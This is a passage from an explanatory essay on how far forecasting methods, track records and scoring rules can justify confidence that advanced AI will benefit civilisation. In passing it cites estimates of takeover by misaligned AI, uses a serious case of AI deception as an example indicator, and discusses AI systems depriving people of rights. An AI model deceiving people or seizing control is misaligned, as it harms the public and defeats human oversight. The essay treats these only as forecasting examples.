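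Another response, recommended by the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This is good advice for insurers, who can keep adding details about a customer until too few similar customers remain. If we narrow AI's class to technologies that can make plans and invent other technologies, it has no past members, and Laplace's rule again gives 50 percent. Statisticians have methods that help when they make many predictions at once. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that these methods can efficiently reduce the problem across the predictions as a whole but cannot solve it for an individual case, and the arrival of advanced AI is an individual case.

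### Counting the possible outcomes

When there is no usable record, people often turn to the principle of indifference, which means giving possibilities equal probabilities if we have no reason to think one more likely than another. This is why Alexander would give 50 percent to a statement he knew nothing about, and why Laplace's rule starts with equal weights.

If we treat every possibility as equally likely, the probability of benefit depends on how we divide the possibilities up. Dividing them into beneficial and not beneficial gives benefit 50 percent. The survey by Grace and colleagues used five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Each of those would get 20 percent, so the two good ones together would get 40 percent. A pessimist could lower the figure further by listing several kinds of disaster separately, and an optimist could raise it by doing the same with kinds of success.

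Evidence reduces the difference, but slowly. A version of Laplace's rule for five outcomes starts with one imaginary case of each, two of them good. After 18 real cases, all good, it gives 20/23, or 87 percent, while the version with two outcomes gives 95 percent. Reaching 95 percent with five outcomes takes 55 good cases in a row. This gap comes entirely from the number of outcomes listed, since both versions use the same facts about AI and history.

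### Looking back on a history that people survived

A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to study it. Any society that studies its past will therefore find that it has survived, however dangerous that past was, so its survival may not be evidence of safety at all.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, calculated how misleading the record could be. They had mainly natural dangers in mind, such as asteroids and giant volcanic eruptions. In their example, there is a 50 percent chance of a giant eruption in a million years, and humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on only 50 of them. Adding the 500 planets without an eruption leaves 550 planets with people. The inhabitants of just 50 of those, or 9 percent, would find an eruption in their past, while the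 true chance of 50 percent is 5.5 times as high.

Risk estimates based on history have larger errors for deadlier events. No one would ever find evidence of an eruption that nobody could survive, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly cause extinction. They call the part of the possible past that observers cannot see the "anthropic shadow". Tegmark and Bostrom used similar reasoning to object to the collider safety argument. Applied to technology, this reasoning would mean that our survival of every invention so far is no evidence about whether inventions can kill everyone.

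Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this is a mistake, because it takes survival as given when survival is itself evidence. For example, suppose people look back over 22 such periods and find two eruptions, a frequency of 1 in 11. They want to know whether the true chance per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11.

1. Surviving all 22 periods is about 79,000 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 11, because frequent eruptions would almost certainly have killed everyone by now.
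2. Among survivors, finding exactly two eruptions is about 15 times as likely if the chance is 1 in 2. Survivors of the lower risk would usually find no eruptions at all.
3. Dividing 79,000 by 15 leaves a likelihood ratio of roughly 5,000 in favour of 1 in 11, the frequency they actually observed.

Ćirković and colleagues' correction matches only the second step. With both steps, the record is about as reliable as a record of coin tosses.

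Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies the Earth from a planet with no eruptions. She could have discovered that humans had died out, so no part of the Earth's past is hidden from her, and it seems reasonable for her to rely on the observed frequency. A human with the same records has the same evidence, except that he knows he is the human, and Thomas sees no reason why that should change the estimate. He admits that his analysis depends on a disputed view about how people should reason when they don't know who or where they are, but it is hard to deny the basic point that long survival would be surprising if the danger were high.

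If Thomas is right, the optimist can use humanity's survival as evidence, though 18 technologies are a small sample. If each had carried a 5 percent chance of destroying civilisation, civilisation would still have had a 40 percent chance of surviving them all. Even at 10 percent each, the chance would have been 15 percent. Thomas's reply also concerns dangers that recur at a steady rate, and he says that we have little evidence about new kinds of catastrophe.

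### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many white balls, some grey ones and no black ones so far. Bostrom attributes the lack of black balls to luck and thinks wisdom had little to do with it.

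Bostrom's example is nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states had nuclear weapons when Bostrom was writing. But nobody knew that beforehand. Suppose that anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A few people in every country would have wanted to destroy a city. Other physicists would have found the method too, so governments could not have kept it secret for long, and they could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass, metal and batteries.

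Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at preventing crime and at solving global problems together. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. He considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

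A long run of white balls is weak evidence that an urn contains no black ball. If one of an urn's 1,000 balls is black, the first 200 draws have an 80 percent chance of missing it. Someone who was initially 50 percent confident that the urn contained a black ball would still be 44 percent confident after drawing 200 white balls.

Critics object that inventions, unlike balls in an urn, affect one another. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some inventions are antidotes to others. Cheap and effective vaccines would make engineered diseases much less dangerous. A comment on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)* suggests that each ball people draw changes the colours of those that remain. The order of discovery then matters. If the urn holds one black ball and one antidote, drawing them one at a time gives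 a 50 percent chance that the black ball comes first, while drawing both together is safe. The essay concludes that broad and fast progress could reduce the danger, whereas Bostrom looks to surveillance and stronger global government. It adds that a world government with such powers might itself commit atrocities.

The objection about antidotes is a good one, and Bostrom partly allows for it by saying that protective technology can end a period of vulnerability. But the conclusion that faster progress is safer requires every black ball to have an antidote that arrives before the damage is done. The essay argues that the antidotes almost certainly exist, partly because it puts the frequency of black balls at no more than about 1 in 500 million. It claims only that faster progress makes an antidote more likely to arrive in time. The frequency estimate makes sense only if hundreds of millions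 of small inventions count as draws, and a safe record with inventions such as corkscrews and zips is no guide to AI.

The urn is also a limited challenge to optimism about AI, because it concerns what happens if people keep drawing balls, while the optimist's claim is about one particular ball. In the urn with 1,000 balls, if one of the 800 that remain is black, the chance of drawing it next is only 1 in 800. To get a serious risk from AI, a pessimist has to add that the AI ball differs from the others in a way that makes it more likely to be black. Bostrom allows for this in a refinement that the essay quotes, where the balls have textures that give some clue to their colour. AI's ability to make plans and help invent its own successors would be a clue that the ball is black, while people's ability to test and retrain a system before releasing it would be a clue that it isn't.

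## How forecasts are scored and what the record shows

The history of technology might support 95 percent confidence in a beneficial outcome, and so might the track record of the people making the forecasts. If events that someone calls 95 percent likely nearly always happen, that person's opinion about AI deserves more attention than the opinion of someone whose record is unknown. Comparing forecasters requires a way to score them.

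### Rules that reward honest probabilities

The most common score is the Brier score, which Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, likens to the squared errors that statisticians use when they fit a line to data:

**Brier penalty = (forecast − outcome)²**

The forecast is a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The penalty for a forecast of 95 percent is 0.0025 (0.05 squared) if the event happens and 0.9025 (0.95 squared) if it does not.

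The logarithmic score depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

**logarithmic penalty = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)**

| Forecast | Brier penalty if the event happens | Brier penalty if it does not | Logarithmic penalty if the event happens | Logarithmic penalty if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 1.61 |
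| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 99.99% | almost 0 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 9.21 |

As a wrong forecast approaches certainty, its logarithmic penalty rises much faster than its Brier penalty. If an event doesn't happen, someone who gave it a 99.99 percent chance gets a Brier penalty only about a tenth larger than someone who gave it 95 percent, but a logarithmic penalty three times as large. Someone who gave it 100 percent gets a Brier penalty of 1 and an infinite logarithmic penalty.

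Under both rules, forecasters minimise the penalty they expect by reporting what they really believe. Suppose a person's credence is *p* and they report *q*. Their expected Brier penalty is:

**p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)**

The last term doesn't depend on q, and (q − p)² is zero when q equals p, so the expected penalty is smallest there. The optimist, whose credence is 0.95, expects a penalty of 0.0475 for reporting 95 percent, 0.05 for reporting 100 percent and 0.07 for reporting 80 percent. The expected logarithmic penalty, −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), is also smallest when q equals p.

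Some scoring rules that look reasonable reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. If the penalty were simply the distance between forecast and outcome, an optimist who was 95 percent confident would expect a penalty of 0.095 for saying 95 percent but only 0.05 for saying 100. Anyone who thought an event more likely than not would minimise their expected penalty by claiming to be certain.

Calibration, which Decker calls "kind of a dumb standard" to use alone, is one part of the Brier score. We can split the average penalty over many questions into three parts:

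**average penalty = miscalibration − discrimination + difficulty**

Miscalibration measures how far the stated probabilities are from how often the events happened. Discrimination measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from events that don't. Difficulty depends only on the questions, and is 0.25 when half the events happen. In a sport without draws, a market that gives every team a 50 percent chance of winning scores 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. A market that gives one team in each game a 100 percent chance, and is wrong in 1 percent of games, scores 0.0001 − 0.2401 + 0.25 = 0.01. The second market is slightly worse calibrated but far more useful, although its errors would make its logarithmic score infinitely bad.

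### How little one outcome can settle

Suppose one forecaster gives a 95 percent probability that AI will be beneficial and another gives 80 percent. If AI turns out to be beneficial, the first forecaster scores better under either rule, but the likelihood ratio in their favour is only 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19.

If we start with no preference between the two forecasters, we need odds of 19 to 1 to be 95 percent confident that the first one's probabilities are right. Each success multiplies the odds by 1.19, so passing 19 takes 18 successes in a row. Even if 95 percent is exactly right for every question, the chance of such a run is only 40 percent. A failure is four times as probable on the second forecaster's view, so each failure cancels about eight successes. On average the comparison would take around 30 questions. Telling a 95 percent forecaster from a 90 percent one would take 55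 successes in a row.

Civilisation can't repeat its first development of advanced AI, so no such series is possible. The claim could also take decades to test. Of the three testable versions given earlier, two depend on events up to 2050 and the third on a poll in 2100, when most of today's forecasters will be dead.

Extinction creates a further problem because nobody would be left to score the forecast. Suppose someone gives an 85 percent chance to a beneficial outcome, 10 percent to extinction and 5 percent to a future in which people survive but are worse off. If the forecast is scored only when people survive, this person minimises their expected penalty by reporting a chance of benefit of 85 ÷ 90, or about 94 percent. A rule that normally rewards honesty would then reward exaggerating by nine percentage points. For a question about extinction itself, the best report would be zero, because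 forecasts could be scored only if extinction did not happen.

### How well high probabilities hold up

Forecasters do much better on ordinary questions than their critics might expect. A team led by psychologist Michael Gilead at Tel Aviv University tested this in a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The team used 1,014,122 forecasts covering ten years and twelve subjects, including elections, geopolitics and technology. The forecasts came from Metaculus, a forecasting site, and from three prediction markets, Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold. On prediction markets, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the probability.

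*The knowability of the future*, the preprint of the study by Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, reports that events happened about as often as the stated probabilities implied. In *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, Tabarrok (2026) wrote that he was not surprised by this result.

But good overall calibration can hide errors in particular subjects. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026) reports that the platforms overestimated the probability of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated the probability of those involving elections. If, hypothetically, 90 percent of the technology events given a 95 percent probability happened, and 100 percent of the election events given the same probability did, an equal mix of the two would look perfectly calibrated. A forecast about advanced AI involves at least two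 of the subjects where the platforms' probabilities were too high.

Smaller studies disagree about how far to trust these markets. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) covers 1,141 of the company's own markets over 12 years and reports an average gap of less than one percentage point between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Hypermind was assessing itself, but its result agrees with the much larger study. Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University examined 2,500 markets with $2.5 billion in trades. According to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, they found Polymarket the least accurate of the platforms they compared and Kalshi the next least accurate, and suggested that prediction markets encourage traders to follow the herd.

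Subject knowledge may matter too. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) point out in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* that people who bet on epidemics are self-selected and typically have no expertise in how diseases spread. Heavy betting doesn't seem to make up for a lack of expertise. Decker did not find that markets with more money in them were systematically more accurate, or that accuracy improved in the short run when traders who had just won other bets added more money.

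This is still good evidence that forecasts made with 95 percent confidence can come true about 95 percent of the time. But it comes from crowds of forecasters, whose individual errors partly cancel, and from questions that somebody could settle. One optimist's confidence about the future of civilisation differs in both respects.

### Forecasts several years ahead

The Tel Aviv data included questions that ran for years, and forecasts were already well calibrated a quarter of the way through a contract. They became more accurate as the end approached, mainly because people got better at telling which events would happen. The early calibration is encouraging, but a quarter of the way through a one-month contract, only about three weeks remain. Good calibration early in a contract doesn't show how well people would forecast a question about 2100.

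Few studies have scored forecasts made five years or more in advance. There are plenty of old predictions, but many are too vague to score. Open Philanthropy, which looked into the problem, cites a 1964 prediction that reliable weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can score this without deciding how accurate a "reliable" forecast has to be. Another, from 1983, was that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for "a significant number of farms" by 2000. A forecast that AI will benefit civilisation is just as vague until somebody specifies the details.

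Social change is hard to predict even over short periods. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes a study in which teams of social scientists made monthly forecasts of life satisfaction, political polarisation and other measures over a year. On average, the teams did no better than simple statistical models, such as one that assumes the historical average will continue. Life satisfaction is one measure people might use to judge whether AI has been beneficial.

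High confidence is also harder to justify over a long period, because there is more time for something to go wrong. Someone who is 95 percent confident that an outcome will hold for one year allows a 5 percent chance of failure. To be equally confident that it will hold every year until 2100, they have to believe the average annual chance of failure is only about 0.07 percent, or 1 in 1,400.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

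The best-known attempt to apply forecasting methods to human survival is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, some of them specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological threats. Participants answered questions about the coming decades, first alone and then in discussion with others, and could revise their forecasts. The institute paid bonuses for persuasive explanations and for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts, because it could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy.

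| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts in the relevant field |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Those who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so part of the disagreement may reflect how dangerous people think the world is in general.

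The experts were not a random sample. About 42 percent of them had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement more worried about AI than most, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. But people who already think AI might kill everyone have good reason to attend such meetups, so their concern may have come first. Roughly half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. People willing to spend months debating human extinction with strangers may also be unusually open to the idea that it could happen.

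Survival until 2100 would do almost nothing to settle the dispute, because it is only 1.027 times as probable under the superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate of extinction risk from AI as under the experts' 3 percent. Humanity would have to survive about 110 such centuries to produce odds of 19 to 1 in the superforecasters' favour. Extinction by AI would favour the experts by about 8 to 1, but no one would be alive to score the forecasts.

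By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, providing an early test of short-range accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the subjects of these questions, including bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI benchmarks. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Their short-range records therefore give us no reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38 percent to the experts' 3 percent.

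Both groups badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent, that an AI system would achieve a gold-level result by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems did so in July 2025. The Brier penalties for these forecasts are 0.95 and 0.84, while a forecast of 50 percent would have received 0.25. The superforecasters had been almost 98 percent confident that it would not happen, more confident than our optimist is at 95 percent.

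One such miss proves little, because a calibrated forecaster who gives many different events a 2.3 percent chance will see about 1 in 43 of them happen. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that superforecasters also repeatedly underestimated results on AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2023. Repeated errors in the same direction are much harder to attribute to bad luck.

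### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after 2023. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened by October 2026. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, an expert panel that Todd had joined in August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
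|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time, measured in human working time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
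| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts predicted faster progress than most, so typical forecasters missed by even more. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd suggests that anyone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done quite well.

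The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI published the solution in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance of happening by December 2027, for a Brier penalty of 0.86. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called the forecast "pure fantasy" when Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, predicted such a result in July 2025.

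Todd's list may make forecasters look worse than they are. Most of its entries are median forecasts, and about half of outcomes should exceed the median even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. Three of Todd's own formal forecasts fell within the range Todd had given, and the two that missed predicted slower progress than occurred. The errors are also related, since Todd traces many of them to a single doubt in early 2025 about whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would continue. If it did, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue would all be too low, so five misses may count for little more than one.

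Forecasters have also had successes. Most, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now. An undated analysis by Metaculus found that its forecasts on AI questions clearly beat simple baselines. Metaculus rejected a claim that its yes-or-no forecasts about AI were "near chance", because the claim relied either on a small subset of the questions or on a dubious assumption. Todd's results are harder to reconcile with the Tel Aviv finding that forecasting platforms overestimate technological events. The most likely explanation is that "technology" covers far more than AI benchmarks, so forecasters can expect too much of technology in general and too little of AI.

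### What the record says about AI's value

Forecasters who underestimated how fast AI would improve may have underestimated its benefits, its dangers or both, so their errors don't count in the optimist's favour. Faster progress could bring cures and cheap goods sooner, but it also leaves less time to learn how to control the systems or adapt to them. LEAP's median expert expected both larger health gains and a higher risk of catastrophe if progress was rapid.

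In the superforecasters' case, the error does suggest a revision, because their estimate of extinction risk was low partly because they expected slow progress. When the tournament asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence or a similarly powerful technology would exist by 2070, their median estimate of AI extinction risk by 2100 rose from 0.38 percent to above 1.5 percent. In a survey at the end of the tournament, they gave only a 13 percent chance that AI able to replace human workers cheaply would arrive by 2070. A superforecaster who now thought such AI almost certain by then should put the risk much higher than 0.38 percent. The new figure could still be below the experts' 3 percent, and it would not be an estimate of benefit.

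Over the last 18 months, forecasters were right about AI's effects on jobs and growth, even though they were wrong about benchmarks. An optimist could argue that the effects on people are what matter. But AI has had little time to affect the whole economy, and it is much easier to predict that most things will stay the same for a year or two than to predict what happens once they change.

People also disagree about whether skill on short-range questions carries over to long-range ones. One reason to think it does is that good forecasters tend to avoid mistakes that would be just as harmful on long-range questions, such as ignoring base rates or claiming certainty. It would also be odd to prefer one stranger's opinion about 2100 to another's if the first stranger's predictions about next year usually fail. On the other hand, forecasters improve through feedback, and long-range questions provide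 hardly any. The questions on which superforecasters earned their reputation typically ran for no more than two years. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that even for AI forecasting systems, which now match the best humans on traditional questions, nobody yet knows how accuracy declines on less traditional ones.

Forecasters with excellent records also disagree with one another. Samotsvety, a small group with outstanding results in forecasting competitions, gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came first. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent was for extinction, which is a different event, but the gap is too large for that difference to explain easily. At least one of these groups must be far less reliable on this subject than it has been on short-range questions.

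Even perfect calibration on short-range forecasts would not by itself justify 95 percent confidence that advanced AI will benefit civilisation. Suppose an optimist's 95 percent forecasts about the next year come true 95 percent of the time, and there is a 60 percent chance that this skill carries over to the long-term effects of AI. Suppose also that, if it doesn't carry over, we would put the chance of benefit at 60 percent. Someone relying on this forecaster should then be 81 percent confident (0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60).

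The Forecasting Research Institute plans to measure how well short-range accuracy predicts long-range accuracy by comparing its tournament participants' results on questions that end in 2024, 2030 and 2050. A strong correlation between accuracy on the 2024 and 2030 questions would support trusting good short-range forecasters, but only for forecasts up to eight years ahead. The 2050 results may come too late to inform decisions about whether to build advanced AI.

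## Checks that do not wait for the outcome

Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to act on it, but some checks give results sooner. Forecasters can name early events that would change their minds, predict what other skilled people will say, or bet. Anyone can also look at how a forecaster's estimate has changed over the years, or compare it with the forecasts of AI systems, which now do about as well as the best human forecasters on short-range questions.

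### Early indicators

Someone who is 95 percent confident of a beneficial outcome should be able to say what would lower that number. Suppose an optimist says that a serious case of AI deception by 2030 would lower their confidence to 80 percent, and that there is a 20 percent chance of such a case. Their confidence today has to equal the average of the two possible later values, weighted by how likely each is. So if no serious case occurs by 2030, their confidence has to rise to 98.75 percent, because 0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 98.75 = 95. If the optimist thinks 98.75 percent is far too high, they have to change at least one of the other numbers.

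*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) collected indicators of this kind for the risk of extinction. The researchers interviewed 24 people for about an hour each, 21 of them experts on AI or existential risk and three of them superforecasters. Each person estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would change the estimate a lot. A tree shows how the estimate changes depending on whether each event happens. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with precise rules for settling them. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used this round to choose 13 questions for a longer survey.

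The method gives each question a "value of information", which can be expressed as the share of a person's uncertainty about extinction that they expect the answer to remove. The scale runs from zero, for a question whose answer would change nothing, to 100 percent, for one whose answer would remove all the uncertainty. To score well, a question must be about an event that has a reasonable chance of happening and would change the person's estimate of extinction risk if it did.

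The superforecasters' most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether AI systems would deprive people of basic rights. The answer is yes if AI systems in some country do any of several things, such as freezing the assets of at least 1 percent of the population for over a year, or keeping at least 5 percent of voting-age citizens out of a national election. On average, the superforecasters gave this a 16 percent chance and said a yes would multiply their estimate of extinction risk by 13. But they expected the answer to remove only 3.55 percent of their uncertainty.

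Most of that came from one person, who gave the event a 0.5 percent chance and said it would raise their estimate of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent. Half of that 0.1 percent therefore lay in futures where the event happens (0.5 percent of 10 percent is 0.05 percent), and the question scored 25 percent for them. The other seven superforecasters' scores averaged only about 0.5 percent. Three of them would not have changed their estimate, and one would have lowered it.

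The questions due by 2030 were still, on average, nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. A well-known bet on whether a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, for example, scored 0.27 percent. This suggests that most of the AI milestones people argue about online would hardly change how likely a superforecaster thinks extinction is.

The same event can also push people's estimates further apart. One question was whether, by 2070, there will still be no AI system that has very broad abilities and also does well on alignment tests. The concerned experts said this outcome would raise their estimate of extinction risk by about half, while the superforecasters said it would lower theirs by a fifth, possibly because they took it to mean that nobody had built such capable AI at all.

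Forecasters may not keep to their promised changes, either. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, one superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose from 0.1 to 0.4 percent and another's from 1 to 4.2 percent, years before any of the deadlines. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that news or the exercise of thinking through scenarios may explain this. They propose checking from 2030 whether forecasters update as they said they would. A forecaster who does may still be wrong about what the events imply. For example, an optimist might drop to 80 percent after a serious deception, as promised, when perhaps they should have dropped to 40 percent.

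### Reciprocal scoring

Another approach is to reward forecasters for predicting each other's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose dividing people with strong forecasting records into two separate teams and asking each person to predict the other team's median forecast, with larger prizes for closer predictions. Scoring doesn't require knowing the outcome, so the method works for questions about the distant future or about what would have happened under a different policy.

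If forecasters expect the other team to research a question carefully and answer honestly, they can best predict its answer by doing the same. But they could also settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. The lazy answer is zero, a quick search gives 100 million, and careful modelling gives 500 million. All three answers are stable, because anyone who switches alone loses the prize. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the careful work, only 500 million is stable.

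Experiments with reciprocal scoring are encouraging. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary scoring against real outcomes, or a control group with neither. The two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and the researchers judged that the resulting ranking of the policies held up well in hindsight. However, the first study had to use questions with known answers, and people may converge on the truth more easily for those than for questions about the next 75 years.

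Scoring forecasters on agreement can also reward a shared error. Suppose both teams give advanced AI a 95 percent chance of being beneficial because everyone assumes that today's methods of controlling AI will work on much more capable systems. One forecaster finds a flaw in that assumption and privately lowers her estimate to 70 percent. If the penalty is the squared distance from the other team's median, she receives a penalty of 0.0625 for reporting 70 percent and none for reporting 95 percent, even if she is right about the flaw.

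Karger and colleagues suggest two remedies for this problem. One is to recruit only forecasters with excellent records, so that nobody expects the other team to be biased, although those records are mostly on short-range questions. The other is to use large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of discovering some fact, there is only a 0.5 percent chance that all of them miss it (0.9 to the 50th power). This works for something like an obscure foreign article, but much less well for an assumption that a whole field makes.

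The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for its questions about the years after 2030. Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that the participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088 percent for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters. The top fifth of experts, which consisted of only five people, had a median of 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all experts.

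This would favour the lower estimates if people who are better at predicting other forecasters are also better at predicting the distant future. Some evidence links this skill to short-range accuracy, but its connection with long-range accuracy is unknown. The superforecasters also scored higher because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, since both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have often discussed forecasts with each other, so they may simply have known each other's views.

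In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would extend the idea to judging explanations and the choice of questions. They argue that even modest gains in knowledge, useful only for planning one to five years ahead, could save enough lives in expectation to be well worth pursuing. Such gains are a more realistic aim than validating a forecast for 2100.

### Betting on extinction

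Prediction markets are good at combining opinions about elections, but nobody would be alive to collect the winnings from a bet on human extinction. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if AI causes extinction by 2050 sells for five cents. A pessimist who thinks this has a 20 percent chance would consider the contract underpriced, but would still lose five cents by buying it, because they could never spend the payout.

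A pessimist would do better to buy the contract that pays $1 if humanity survives than the one that pays on extinction. Bought at 95 cents, the survival contract makes a five-cent profit in every future where people are alive to spend it. Optimists want to buy it too, so its price rises towards a dollar and the price of the extinction contract falls towards zero, whatever traders believe. An extinction contract priced at one cent would therefore not show that traders put the risk at 1 percent. Some people might buy extinction contracts hoping to resell them at a higher price when the public gets worried, but the price would then reflect guesses about later buyers, who would also be unable to spend a payout after extinction.

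A contract that pays if AI turns out to be beneficial can at least pay its winners. Its price would still overstate the probability of benefit, because traders would ignore the futures in which everyone is dead, just as a forecaster does when scores count only if people survive. The wait for payment, however, lowers the price. At 4 percent interest, a dollar in 2100 is worth about five and a half cents now, so someone who is 95 percent confident of benefit should pay only about five cents for a contract that pays a dollar then, unless the exchange pays interest on deposits.

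One way round the problem is for an optimist to pay the pessimist $100 today, and for the pessimist to repay a larger sum in 2050 if humanity still exists. Ignoring ordinary interest, a pessimist who gives extinction a 20 percent chance would agree to repay up to $125, because there is an 80 percent chance of having to do so. This adds about 0.9 percentage points a year to the interest on the loan, compared with about 0.2 points for someone who gives extinction a 5 percent chance. Lenders would hardly notice the difference, because the chance that a stranger fails to repay a 24-year loan matters much more. The arrangement also requires a pessimist who wants the money now.

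Markets work better for events that people will be around to observe, such as a costly cyberattack or a rise in life expectancy. They can also offer conditional contracts, which refund everyone's money if a stated condition does not come true. Karger and colleagues explain why these contracts can fail to measure a policy's effect. A government is more likely to require masks when a pandemic is severe, so a forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still expect more deaths with a mask rule than without one. Similarly, if governments restrict AI mainly after frightening accidents, contract prices could indicate more harm with restrictions than without them, even if the restrictions help.

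The optimist also claims that AI will cause the benefit. A prediction market could estimate the chance that people will be richer in 2050, but it could not settle bets on how rich they would have been without AI.

### How much a credence should move

It is also possible to test a forecaster's record of changing their mind. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, study people who revise their credences by Bayes' rule. Such people can change their minds a lot, but on average they must become more certain as they do so. To make this exact, let *p* be the credence now and *q* the credence later, and measure uncertainty by p(1 − p), which is largest at 50 percent and zero at 0 or 100 percent. Then:

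**expected value of (q − p)² = p(1 − p) − expected value of q(1 − q)**

The left side is the expected squared movement, and the right side is the expected reduction in uncertainty. They are equal because people who update correctly cannot expect their credence to rise or fall on average. If they expected a change, they should already have made it. The average of *q* is therefore *p*, and both sides simplify to the average of q² minus p². Over several revisions, the squared movements add up.

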